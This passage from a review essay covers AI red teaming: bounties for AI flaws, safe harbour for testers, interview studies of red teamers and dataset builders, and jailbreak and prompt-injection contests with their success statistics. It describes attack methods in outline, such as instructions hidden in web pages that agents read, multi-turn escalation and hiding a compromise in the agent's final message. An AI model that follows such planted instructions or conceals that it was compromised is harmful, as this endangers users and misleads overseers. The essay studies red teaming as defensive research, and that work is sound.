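Sprague thinks people still have an advantage with flaws that depend on how a business works, such as a refund process that a customer could abuse. The library's booking app had this kind of flaw. She declined to predict how long the advantage would last. A direct comparison of AI agents with professionals is better evidence than a platform's opinion.

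OpenAI has responded by paying more for good reports. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the company more than quadrupled its typical rewards for medium to critical security flaws in November 2026. It pays extra for clear reports with a reliable demonstration, which save its engineers time. It also added loyalty bonuses and short campaigns for newly launched features. Both address the pattern that Maillart and colleagues found, since the bonuses give hunters a reason to stay and the campaigns recreate the rush of a launch. OpenAI's engineers also use its own models to search for vulnerabilities, so outside hunters now compete with the company as well as with one another.

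### Bounties for flaws in AI

When OpenAI opened its first bounty programme in 2023, it paid up to $20,000 for ordinary security flaws but asked people to report unsafe model behaviour through a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that such issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Unsafe behaviour is harder to fix than a hole in a website, which an engineer can close and then check, because training a model to refuse one jailbreak may leave many rewordings that still work.

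ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* reports that the company later raised its top security reward to $100,000. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a separate Safety Bug Bounty. It covers several kinds of problem:

- text planted by an outsider that takes over a user's AI agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private information
- agents that take harmful or forbidden actions in other ways
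- model output that reveals the company's proprietary information
- ways round the company's account restrictions and controls on automation

Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI runs occasional private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological weapons.

Most items on this list resemble traditional security problems, with an attacker, a victim and something the company can fix. OpenAI will consider other flaws that lead directly to harm, but only if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It gave similar reasoning in 2023. Someone who found that a model gently encouraged users' delusions would have trouble meeting the remediation requirement, however much harm the model's behavior did.

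OpenAI also requires that planted text take over an agent at least half the time. The rule makes reports easy to check and discourages people from submitting a single lucky result. But an attack that works one time in ten wouldn't qualify, even though it would harm about 1,000 users if 10,000 agents read the text.

Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, put the top reward for safety flaws at $7,500, when the maximum for security flaws was $100,000. A hunter who could do both would give up a lot of money to work on safety. Google's experience suggests that skilled people notice such differences.

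In August 2024 Anthropic invited selected hunters to look for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a model to answer a wide range of dangerous questions, and offered up to $15,000 for each. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for ones that defeated a new safeguard against weapons-related requests. Requiring a jailbreak to be universal addresses part of OpenAI's objection, because a method that works on many questions probably points to a general weakness that the company can study. But such a programme gives hunters no reason to report a narrow failure, even a serious one.

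Both companies kept their bounty work on biological weapons private. Publishing a working method of getting weapons advice from a model would be reckless. But bounty hunters learn mainly from published reports, so this part of the craft will spread slowly, through the few people who are invited.

### Bounties for algorithmic harms

Users had complained that Twitter's software for cropping pictures seemed to prefer white faces. In 2021, the company released the code and offered prizes to people who could show how it caused harm. The offer lasted about a week, which made it closer to a contest than to a standing bounty.

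Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won the $3,500 first prize. He generated artificial faces, altered them step by step, and recorded which changes made the software rate a face as more worth showing. The software tended to favour faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Other entrants showed that it could crop out people with white hair and that it favoured Latin script over Arabic. The entrants had to compare many ordinary cases, because no single picture could have proved any of these patterns. The contest shows that a company can get bounty hunters to do such work by asking for it and publishing scoring rules.

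The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against bias in AI, examined whether other companies should follow. In *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?* (2022), Kenway, François and colleagues drew on a literature review and interviews with security practitioners, including executives at HackerOne. They found that companies had already extended bounties beyond security. Google and Facebook, for example, paid for reports of data abuse, and the games company Rockstar paid for reports that its software had wrongly flagged players as cheats. But nobody had worked out good practice for such programmes.

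They mainly warn that a bounty is no use to a company that can't act on the reports. Security teams already have procedures for ranking and repairing flaws, but few companies had anything similar for discrimination. If a model gives slightly worse answers to speakers of one dialect, someone has to decide how serious that is, and there may be no engineer whose job is to fix it. Managers in Plantin and Hurel's study had trouble finding who was responsible even for ordinary security flaws.

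Kenway and colleagues also wanted companies to recruit beyond computer science. A person who has lost a benefit because of a faulty algorithm may know more about the harm than a professional hacker, but won't have the tools or vocabulary that a bounty programme expects. Paying such people only when they succeed would bring all the problems of piecework to those who can least afford to work unpaid. Platforms depend on companies for income, so they tend to side with the companies on whether to publish a report. AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms* (2022) lists a guarantee of some form of public disclosure among the League's proposals.

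### Safe harbour for AI testers

Bounty hunters attack other people's computers, which may be illegal without permission. Many programmes therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against anyone who follows the rules. Sixteen of Akgul's 24 interviewees called it risky to work without one, and eight recalled companies taking legal action against hunters. Only four of the 56 people in the first survey thought to mention safe harbour, perhaps because hunters notice it mainly when it is missing.

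People who test AI models without an invitation also risk losing access. They usually reach a model through an account, and a tester who sends it dozens of dangerous requests looks just like someone who wants the answers. The company can end the research by closing the account, without going to court. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked developers to commit not to sue people doing research in good faith or suspend their accounts.

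One objection is that malicious users would all claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested either letting trusted outside institutions, such as universities, vouch for testers or giving suspended testers a proper way to appeal. The first option protects companies better, but it favours people with academic connections. Many of the hackers who embarrassed Microsoft in the 1990s had no institution to vouch for them.

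Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes with a wide scope, and a centre that would pass reports to every developer affected in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Such a centre matters more for AI than for most software, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on its rivals' models too. A tester who tells only one company leaves the others exposed, and a bounty from that company may come with an agreement that forbids telling anyone else.

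Coordinated disclosure also assumes that a fix will be ready before the details are published. Ninety days is usually long enough to fix a flaw in a website. For a jailbreak, the developer may have only a partial defence by then, and other developers may not have started on theirs. Waiting longer protects users from people who would copy the method, but not from attackers who have already found it themselves.

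## Interview studies of people who red team AI

Bug bounties and safe harbours help only people who know how to test a model, and at the end of 2022 hardly anyone had trained for it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and users almost immediately began posting screenshots of jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in December 2022 and January 2023. Other researchers have since interviewed staff testers in China, academics who build collections of test prompts, and the organisers and participants of public testing events. These groups have little in common beyond being called red teamers, so a finding about one may not hold for the others.

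### The first winter of ChatGPT

Inie and colleagues started with the people who posted most about breaking models and asked each of them to suggest others. Their interviewees included a penetration tester, several professors, a game designer, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. Eight had doctorates, and two had stopped at high school. A handful belonged to a company's red team, but most attacked models in their own time. Nearly all were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to talk.

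The interviews lasted just under an hour on average. After the first one, the researchers began asking people to share their screens and think aloud while attacking a model, to try to bring out tacit knowledge. Votipka had watched reverse engineers for much the same reason.

The participants had no agreed name for what they were doing. Six called it prompt engineering and only four called it red teaming. Others offered scrying, alchemy and spellcasting. Inie and colleagues settled on "red teaming" themselves, because of five traits they saw in the interviews:

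- The activity is limit-seeking, meaning that people try to make a model do what its creators did not want.
- The people doing it mean no harm.
- They write their attacks by hand.
- It is a team effort, even without a formal team, because people build on one another's posts.
- It takes an "alchemist mindset", a readiness to mix things together and see what happens without knowing why.

Two of these traits reflect whom the researchers chose more than the activity itself. They wanted to study people who wrote attacks by hand, and they recruited people who published their results, which criminals tend not to do. A fraudster who jailbreaks a model for money may use the same skills but falls outside the definition. Steinmetz's account of hacking as a craft was circular in a similar way. The other three traits are more informative, because the interviewees could have described solitary, methodical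 work and mostly didn't.

The researchers also collected the metaphors participants used. Participants most often described the model as a fortress, with walls, guards and back doors. Some talked about pushing it into a corner, and others about steering it, bending it or invoking it like a god. The fortress metaphor has a long history in security and suits a model that guards dangerous information, but it suits other failures badly. One interviewee told a counselling model he was testing about some everyday problems, "nothing crazy", and it suggested suicide without his having to get past any defences. Inie and colleagues note that metaphors can influence people's reasoning without their noticing, but they did not test whether the fortress metaphor changed what anyone looked for.

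The alchemist mindset is partly an admission of ignorance. One participant rejected the word "toolbox" because people know what a tool does, and said he had something more like a "pile of powders and potions". He thought that talking about magic stopped him from believing he understood the models. The reverse engineer who recognised a deck of cards in a program could say what had tipped him off and check that he was right, whereas an AI red teamer could say what he had typed but could only guess why it worked, because he couldn't see inside the system. Some participants gave a model secret instructions of their own, so that they could at least check whether an attack had really exposed those instructions.

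One participant worked more systematically, drawing up a grid with methods of attack along one side and characteristics such as race, gender, age and disability along the other, then working through the combinations to see where the model failed more often. This is close to a designed experiment, like the winning entry in Twitter's image-cropping contest.

### Learning by screenshot

Participants learned mostly by trying things. One of them would start with an idle question about what a model might do and fall into "a sort of a trance state of trial and error" for an hour or two. Outside the professional teams, an attack usually took between fifteen minutes and an afternoon.

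Red teamers also learned from one another. One participant estimated that the core of the community was a dozen people on Twitter and in various group chats. Somebody would post an odd result and the others would try variations on it, which he compared to improvised comedy. Professionals took part too. One company team had started with an academic framework for attacking machine learning, but when it had to test systems that produced text, it started over and did what Twitter users were doing. Professional red teamers from rival employers also shared an invitation-only chat group, a more respectable version of the closed hacker crews of the 1980s.

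Most participants kept no structured record of what they had tried or how the model had answered. They relied on phone notes, stray documents and memory, and many said they ought to do better. One participant who did keep structured records scored models in a spreadsheet. The community's knowledge was therefore scattered across the internet, much of it in screenshots, though a few people helped others by collecting examples and explaining them in blog posts.

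Participants had some reason not to keep records, because developers kept changing their models and attacks stopped working from one week to the next during the study. But people post screenshots of their successes. A newcomer who studied these would learn what had once worked but nothing about the attempts that didn't, and nobody could use them to calculate how often attacks on a model failed. Most of the missing information would have been easy to write down, but people were busy having fun, so it remained what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge.

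One interviewee, asked whether any model could be provoked into misbehaving, could not recall his team ever failing to provoke one. His team's success, like the tiger teams' unbroken record in the early 1970s, may be due to weak targets.

### What carried over from hacking

Many of the participants' habits were familiar from earlier kinds of adversarial work. One participant said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Others set themselves games, such as getting a model to explain how to raise the dead. Participants also cared about credit. One who had written a popular round-up of jailbreaks worried that people would think he had invented them, and another mentioned, with some pride, a post that 100,000 people had seen.

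The participants also believed in demonstrating failures publicly. The round-up's writer wanted the public to see that these systems "break down immediately" when they face a clever opponent, so that people would not trust OpenAI's claim to have them under control. The L0pht had used the same approach on Microsoft. The old dispute over full disclosure hardly came up, perhaps because the models of 2022 could do so little damage. Only one participant recalled being criticised for publicising jailbreaks, and that had happened once.

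The material was new, though. A reader of *Phrack* needed low-level programming to follow its lessons, whereas anyone who could write a sentence could attack ChatGPT and understand the result. One participant challenged friends and family to try. Inie and colleagues cite an experiment by Yu and colleagues in which people without special training jailbroke models, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often. An activity that is easy to start can still leave room for considerable skill. One participant spoke of making "snap judgments about what techniques will work", much as experienced reverse engineers do. ChatGPT was a few weeks old, so he can't have built that intuition through years of using it, but some participants had used its predecessors.

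Results also varied from run to run. An exploit for a memory error will usually work again on the same version of a program, but a model may answer the same request differently each time. One interviewee complained about people who regenerate an answer 100 times, get 12 toxic ones and claim that the model is 12% toxic. That figure is a fair estimate of how often the one request produces a toxic answer, but it is very weak evidence of how toxic the model is in general.

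Screenshots make this worse because they leave out the number of attempts. If a model gives a harmful answer to some request 2% of the time, someone who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of seeing one at least once, and the screenshot will look just like one from a model that fails every time. Hackers could settle an argument by showing that an attack worked, but AI red teamers also have to show how often it works, which they can't do without keeping records.

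The interviewees also disagreed about what counted as a flaw. Several of Inie's participants doubted that offensive language, which got most of the press coverage, was the most harmful thing a model could produce. One said that people were going to be racist or not regardless. Others were looking specifically for offensive output. Singh and colleagues draw on a distinction between risks that people broadly agree on, such as leaking private information, and risks whose definition they dispute, such as unfairness. A hacker who is unsure whether something counts as a vulnerability can usually ask what the system's owner meant to allow, but the owner of a general-purpose model may never have decided.

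Inie and colleagues call their findings a snapshot. Formal red teams for language models barely existed at the time, and many of the techniques they saw have since stopped working. They argue that the underlying ways of thinking will last longer, and point out that later researchers sorted attacks into similar categories. This supports their list of strategies more than their description of the people who red team, because a hobby that a dozen enthusiasts shape in group chats can change a lot once companies start hiring people to do it.

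### Red teaming as a job

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or did closely related work. Most worked for companies or on government projects, and five were university researchers. Their average age was 26, and only two were women. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year, and nobody had done it for more than four.

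Some of them had little room for play in their work. One man checked the comments that a social media platform's model wrote under users' posts. His team of four divided up a list of forbidden keywords and discussed only those words. A government project brought in an expert in crisis management to test its chatbot. The expert received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce them.

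With a keyword list, these testers know immediately whether an attempt has succeeded, as a contest player does on finding the flag. But they will miss any harm a model can do without using a listed word.

Ren and colleagues describe three organisational obstacles, one of which they call resistance. Eleven participants said that testing began only after developers had built the software, when a serious finding means expensive changes and a late launch. One team got an AI weather prediction system to produce reports of invented disasters. The managers were amused at first and thought the material might do well on social media. Then the team broke into the system behind it and found that they could pause the weather sensors, a flaw in the basic design that the defenders could not fix. The managers were furious and ordered a halt. A tester at another firm recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth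 day of an exercise, that the red team should let the defenders win.

The paper therefore recommends that companies red team throughout development. Most of the practitioners whom Singh and colleagues interviewed preferred to do it late, after other checks and before release, because testers don't know until then what the product is for and who will use it. One added that her team tested only major releases, since doing more would cost too much and slow down experiments. Both views seem partly right, because early testers have to guess at the product but can still change its design, while those who wait until the product is clear may find that nobody wants to hear about design problems. A company could do some of each, though a red team of four would be too small to do so.

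The authors use "mediocracy" to mean fixing only enough to stay out of trouble. An engineer at an online shopping company said her company aimed to be "the second least" compliant on AI safety. She explained that regulators were unlikely to single out one firm when violations were so common.

They use "inertia" to mean that testers who work closely with developers come to look where the developers expect them to. One participant said that knowing how colleagues had trained a model drew red teamers towards flaws in the training and made them less creative. The crisis management expert's manager, by contrast, told him to use his imagination and avoid any attack already described online, because the engineers would have fixed it. They may have done so, but the rule kept him from repeating known attacks, which would have been an easy way to check.

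Outside experts did not always solve the problem. Psychologists advising one company on a therapy chatbot recommended questionnaires that were sound in themselves, but users were often confused or annoyed when an AI sent them. The psychologists knew about therapy but had no particular knowledge of how people react to a chatbot.

The red teams also tended to be small and junior. On one project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Ren and colleagues are mainly concerned with how little power such teams have, but being small and junior must also affect how they learn. The four interns had only each other to learn from, without the masters that Lave and Wenger's apprentices worked beside. Techniques did spread within teams. One tester who needed a large supply of misinformation found that ChatGPT could rewrite a single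 false story in many versions, and his colleagues took up the method. Eleven of the 15 participants had high hopes for tools built for automated red teaming but did not rely on the ones available.

Much of this rests on a few vivid stories, several from the same three or four people, and the researchers did not compare what strong and weak teams found. The keyword lists reflect Chinese regulation and may not have close equivalents elsewhere. The pressure on testers to go easy is probably more general and not limited to teams launching an app. In 2003, the Defense Science Board complained that Pentagon red teams lost their independence.

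### Whose expertise counts

Singh and colleagues, whose quoted interviews date from 2023, found that practitioners disagreed about who should red team AI. Some wanted expertise in AI. One was annoyed that companies recruited people more or less off the street, and asked why anyone should believe their results. Others wanted experts in the field where people would use the model. A doctor who also worked on machine learning said that papers testing models on medical exam questions did not reflect the practice of medicine, and that a practising doctor would know where a model was likely to go wrong.

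Practitioners also valued cultural expertise, which comes from belonging to a group that a model might offend or have no information about. A community college student from a small town in India asked a model about the town and got only a general answer. A security professional probably wouldn't have thought of that test, and the student probably wouldn't have checked how the company stored the model.

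Singh and colleagues describe a trade-off familiar from the 1990s missile defence exercises. People who know too little about models don't know where to begin, while people who know a lot tend to look for failures they already know. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), most in-house red teamers have limited knowledge of language, history, law, ethics and culture. This gap is likely at companies that hire mainly from offensive security.

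More recent work suggests that people in other professions now do much of the testing. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists nine studies of manual red teaming with domain experts and four with expert red teamers. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a paper on tests written from the viewpoint of invented characters, describes companies spreading the work among policy analysts, domain experts and product managers as well as AI researchers. Many of these people may not know the vocabulary of adversarial prompting. If companies now work this way, the enthusiasts of 2022 are not typical of today's testers, and training matters more because fewer testers will have taught themselves for fun.

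Contract work can provide some of that training. An academic hired by several companies said she learned something from each model that she could use on the next. But she had a university salary, and she recognised that the arrangement was worse for people who lived on temporary contracts without benefits. Crowdworkers have less reason to develop any skill. Anthropic found that some crowdworkers it paid to attack its models wrote one template and kept changing a few words, because this let them finish more tasks.

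Some contractors avoided discussing a safety problem with the company that had hired them because they might want to write about it later and feared that a private conversation would bring it under their confidentiality agreement. The company wanted to control what outsiders said publicly, but the agreements also led some of them to tell it less.

### The people who write the tests

Much testing now uses datasets of prompts instead of live testers. Researchers assemble hundreds or thousands of prompts and run them on one model after another, so the judgement of whoever wrote the dataset affects every later test that uses it. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had created such datasets or reused them in research. Fifteen were doctoral students and one was a high school student. All had a background in computer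 science.

Twenty of the interviewees thought of red teaming as a search. There are far more possible prompts than anyone could try, and the job is to find as many different prompts as possible that make the model misbehave, without spending too much. Someone who sees it this way will judge an attack method by its success rate and by how varied the successful prompts are.

The other two thought of it as classification. They decided beforehand what counted as, say, hate speech or self-contradiction, and then measured how well the results matched those labels. People who work this way don't have to judge afterwards whether a failure matters, as searchers do, but they won't notice failures outside their categories, including ones nobody had thought of that a search might find.

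Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to participants' training. They associate search with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and classification with research on processing human language. This explanation doesn't fit the sample very well. Twenty participants took the search view, but only four gave machine learning or reinforcement learning as their expertise, while 14 gave language models or language processing. Other researchers' publications may matter more. One participant chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which allowed a fair comparison with their results. Since everyone in the sample came from computer science, the interviews can't show how a lawyer or a social worker would frame the task. None of the 22 had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science.

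The researchers' main criticism is that these datasets leave out the context, the type of interaction and the kind of user. For example, a dataset might include the prompt "How can I eat less?" with no other information. A good answer would depend on whether the model is running in a recipe app or a clinic's chatbot, what the person has written in the previous twenty messages, and whether that person is a fifty-year-old man with high blood pressure or a fourteen-year-old girl with an eating disorder.

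Nineteen of the 22 worked only with single exchanges of this sort, and participants rarely had a particular group of users in mind. Yet a model that refuses a direct request will sometimes comply over a longer conversation that hides the request's purpose. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite an experiment by Singhania and colleagues in which certain models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English.

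Much of the narrowness comes from reusing prompts. Researchers who take prompts from AdvBench or BeaverTails, two widely used collections, also adopt their creators' ideas about harm. One participant noticed that many entries in BeaverTails were rewordings of the same harmful act. Another removed 100 prompts about copyright from a third dataset because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them. People who started from scratch made their own choices. One team testing for prejudice asked people about stigmas and read papers on the subject, then kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

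Participants also had trouble deciding whether an attack had worked, and an attack success rate depends on these decisions. A model may refuse in its first sentence and comply in its third. It may also give made-up bomb-making instructions, which some would count as a failure because the model complied, but others would not because the instructions are useless. A researcher working abroad couldn't decide whether questions about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home. Most participants trusted human judgement more than software, but one had run a competition that produced over two million conversations, far too many for people to read. Other models served as judges, and one participant found that a judge could score the same prompt differently on different occasions.

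Of the 76 people invited, 22 accepted, and only three of those worked in industry, so company datasets may be quite different. The interviews are also older than the publication date suggests. One participant said the field had existed for about a year and a half, counting from ChatGPT's release, which would put that conversation in mid-2024. Another participant's laboratory had lost access to OpenAI's models after the company flagged its research as a rule violation. Longpre and colleagues had proposed their safe harbour to prevent researchers from losing access in this way.

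### The strain of playing the attacker

Someone who tests whether a model will write racist propaganda may have to write like a white supremacist, keep the conversation going, record the results and then do it again. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this interactional labour in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, and contrast it with content moderation, in which people mostly review what others have made. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) argues that a good red teamer needs an "antagonistic imagination". If so, part of the strain of red teaming comes from the skill itself, and testers can't avoid it just by looking at less output.

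Some direct evidence of harm comes from a separate interview study by Zhang and colleagues, in which people who handle harmful AI content described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts, guilt and constant alertness. Ren's interviewees said that most of their companies offered no formal psychological help. One said that his company might give some guidance in meetings, but that staff had to look after their own mental health. The company with the therapy chatbot did arrange counsellors for users who became distressed while helping to test it. When Anthropic asked its crowdworkers about their wellbeing, however, they reported feeling positive about the work.

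These findings needn't conflict. A crowdworker can stop after a few text conversations, whereas an employee may spend months on the job. Ren's participants also found pictures and video especially hard to bear. People who find the work unbearable are likely to leave, so a survey of those still doing it would tend to miss them.

Pendse and colleagues argue that role-playing with a machine can harm testers even though it has no real victim. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she answered a question wrongly. Participants knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress, though weaker ones when she communicated only by text, as a chatbot does. This is good evidence that people react to something even when they know it is artificial, but it covers only reactions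 during the experiment, not lasting damage. For lasting damage, Pendse and colleagues rely on comparisons with soldiers who have killed and with slaughterhouse workers. These comparisons are much less persuasive, because both groups did real harm to living things.

Strain can also affect who does the work. The engineer at the shopping company told Ren and colleagues that the group testing for AI-generated pornography was at first mostly men. Some said the work was affecting their private lives, and they moved to other work or left. Managers thought women were more "stable" and less likely to quit, and gradually gave them all of this testing. This is largely one person's account of one workplace. If it is typical, companies assign some of their most unpleasant testing according to who will put up with it, and lose whatever the people who left had learned.

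*When Testing AI Tests Us* looks for remedies in other professions that face similar demands, such as acting, therapy and conflict photography. *PersonaTeaming* suggests that writing about an invented character in the third person gives testers more psychological distance than speaking as the attacker. That distance might protect them, but it might also make their attacks less convincing. A team could check by having the same testers work both ways and comparing what they found.

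## Public contests to break AI models

A tester can describe in an interview how he attacks a model, but he can't show whether he is better at it than other people. Contests offer a way to compare testers, because hundreds or thousands of people attack the same models under the same rules, and the organisers record what they try. But most contests count successes, which can come from making many attempts as well as from skill.

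### Contests and crowds before 2025

Anthropic paid crowdworkers to build an early record of attacks on AI models. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 people in the United States held short conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. At each turn, a worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave two chances to catch a bad answer. The workers made 38,961 attacks and thought about 35% of them had succeeded. Around 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks.

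The HackAPrompt contest of 2023 drew more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries, who wrote more than 600,000 prompts and competed for $37,500 in prizes. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes the ten challenges, each of which placed a player's text inside instructions for an ordinary task, such as translating a sentence. The player had to make the model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key instead. Players solved nine of the challenges within a few days, although the organisers had thought they were robust. Nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis.

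That August, 2,244 people at DEF CON attacked chatbots from eight developers without knowing which was which. They had fifty minutes, according to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 21 tasks, from extracting a hidden credit card number to getting a model to invent a US law. Players held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 for grading. Graders accepted 2,702 of these, or 42%, although the slides give 45%.

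*Don't Listen To Me* (Yu et al., 2024) describes a smaller but more controlled experiment. All 92 participants tried to get ChatGPT to write a believable fake news story, with no limit on attempts. The researchers classed the 46 who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10 as novices, and the other 46 as experts. Thirty-nine novices and 11 experts began by simply asking for the story, which never worked. The experts generally got more detailed stories and succeeded more often, while some novices failed every time. Half of each group could ask ChatGPT to help design their attacks, but this made no statistically significant difference.

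Participants could stop whenever they liked, though, and Yu and colleagues scored them by their best result and by the sum of all their results. Both scores tend to rise with the number of attempts, so the experts may have scored higher partly because they kept going longer.

### Contests since 2025

Developers have since replaced the models in these early studies. The largest contests now test AI agents, which can read files, browse the web and take actions for a user. Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, ran one in March and April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. They broke every model in all 44 scenarios. Attackers succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they used indirect prompt injection,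 which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads while it works, such as a web page. They succeeded in 5.7% when they addressed the agent directly.

A three-week contest in late 2025, with $40,000 in prizes, focused on these hidden instructions. Participants also had to keep the agent's final message from revealing that anything had gone wrong. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants again broke every model at least once, but broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios.

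Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from Reflection AI, one of the sponsors. In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform, the Arena, with its largest competition yet, which tested agents set up as they are in real products. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the competition offered $300,000 in prizes and planned new scenarios every week until November 2. A person had to direct each agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves.

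### Skill and persistence

Suppose every attempt a player makes on a target has the same chance *p* of succeeding, whatever happened before. The chance of failing *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.01, 300 attempts give about a 95% chance. A player five times as good, with a *p* of 0.05, has about the same chance after only 60 attempts. Both players also average three successes (300 × 0.01 and 60 × 0.05). A scoreboard that lists only who broke the model, or how many times, therefore doesn't show which player is better.

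Real attempts are less independent than this. Suppose a player's method works 5% of the time on one target in five and never on the others. Averaged over all targets, it succeeds 1% of the time. But 300 attempts with that method on a single target give only about a 20% chance of success, because the method can't work on four targets out of five. Persistence helps most when a player has the skill to notice that a method isn't working and try another.

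The published totals give a rough idea of how many attempts people made:

| Contest | Average per person | Share that succeeded | Who or what judged success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers, 2022 | 120 conversations | About 35% | The attackers themselves |
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | 200 practice prompts | 7.7% | A check for the phrase or key |
| DEF CON, 2023 | 8 conversations | 15% | Human graders |
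| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | 900 attempts | 3.4% | AI judges, with appeals to human experts |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 585 attempts | 3.2% | Automatic checks and an AI judge |

The contests counted different things, so these success rates don't show that models became ten times safer. HackAPrompt players succeeded with 7.7% of their practice prompts but 83.2% of the prompts they officially entered, most of which they had presumably tested first. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) warns that inexperienced people and spammers may make most of the attempts in an open contest, so the average success rate can make a model look safer than it would be against a good attacker.

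To separate skill from persistence, organisers would need to publish each person's attempts and successes on each target. If everyone had the same 3.2% chance of success on each attempt, someone who made 1,000 attempts would normally have between about 21 and 43 successes. Someone with 100 successes would almost certainly be more skilled, unless they had picked easier targets. Ganguli and colleagues come closest to this. They assigned workers to models at random, so nobody could look good by choosing weak models, and estimated how harmful a reply each worker tended to get. Some workers were clearly more effective than others. However, workers were paid per completed task, so a low score could mean that a capable person was rushing.

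The results of Gray Swan's late-2025 contest point more to persistence as an explanation for success. The top 50 participants, about a ninth of the total, made roughly 88% of the attempts and had roughly 88% of the successes. If these were the same 50 people, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else. But the 50 with the most attempts may not have been the 50 with the most successes, and the most active participants may have spent more time on the hardest models.

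The top three finishers at DEF CON in 2023 submitted an average of 24 conversations each, while the average participant submitted fewer than three. Graders accepted 58 of the top three's 72 submissions, or 81%, about twice the overall rate. Luck is unlikely to explain such a high rate, but careful choice might, since players could pick easy tasks and submit only conversations they were sure about.

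Another way to identify skill is to give everyone a new target and see who succeeds early. In the late-2025 contest, one person's 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so that person's approach carried over to new targets. Three other people were each the only source of another widely effective group of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues grouped attacks by similarity of wording, and people reuse their own wording, so many groups would have a single author even if many people were inventing the methods.

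Results from a series of contests would also help, because a skilled winner should stay near the top in later contests and a lucky one should not. Someone with a lot of free time should also stay near the top, so the comparison requires each person's number of attempts as well. Gray Swan has run the Arena since September 2024 and could make this comparison if it has kept the records. Kahn reports only that the original Arena's top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at tricking models.

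### How quickly beginners improve

Many people succeed quickly in these contests. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest with 11 challenges that HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. Among players who solved at least one challenge, the median time from opening a first challenge to solving one was about 19 minutes. This median excludes the 287 of 504 registrants who never solved a challenge, and some of the fast solvers were probably experienced hackers.

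The final challenge, which required several steps, was much harder. Of the 124 players who solved at least ten challenges, 73 solved it. Only one of the other 93 did, although 46 tried. Bozdemir and colleagues conclude that a distinct skills gap separates an elite from everyone else. This looks plausible, but the elite may also have put in more hours. The contest data include how often players launched a challenge, but that is a poor guide to how many messages they sent in it.

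Players' success rate in Gray Swan's late-2025 contest stayed roughly constant, apart from a few jumps that may have followed the discovery of an effective method. Players may have become more skilled without raising their success rate, because new scenarios opened partway through and those who had finished the easy ones could move on to harder ones. A better test of learning would give beginners equally difficult targets at the start and end of a contest and count the attempts they needed for each.

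Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that an undergraduate, even a non-technical one, could probably become "pretty competent" without years of experience. His company needs recruits, so he has a reason to be encouraging, but the fast first solves also suggest he is right. He also thinks the work has become more technical. In the first Arena contest, clever players could usually break even the best-defended chatbots within about a day. Attacking an agent now takes far more expertise, because the attacker has to configure a test environment and plant material where the agent will find it. In Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025), where players hacked into networks through coding agents, traditional security skills mattered as much as skill with AI.

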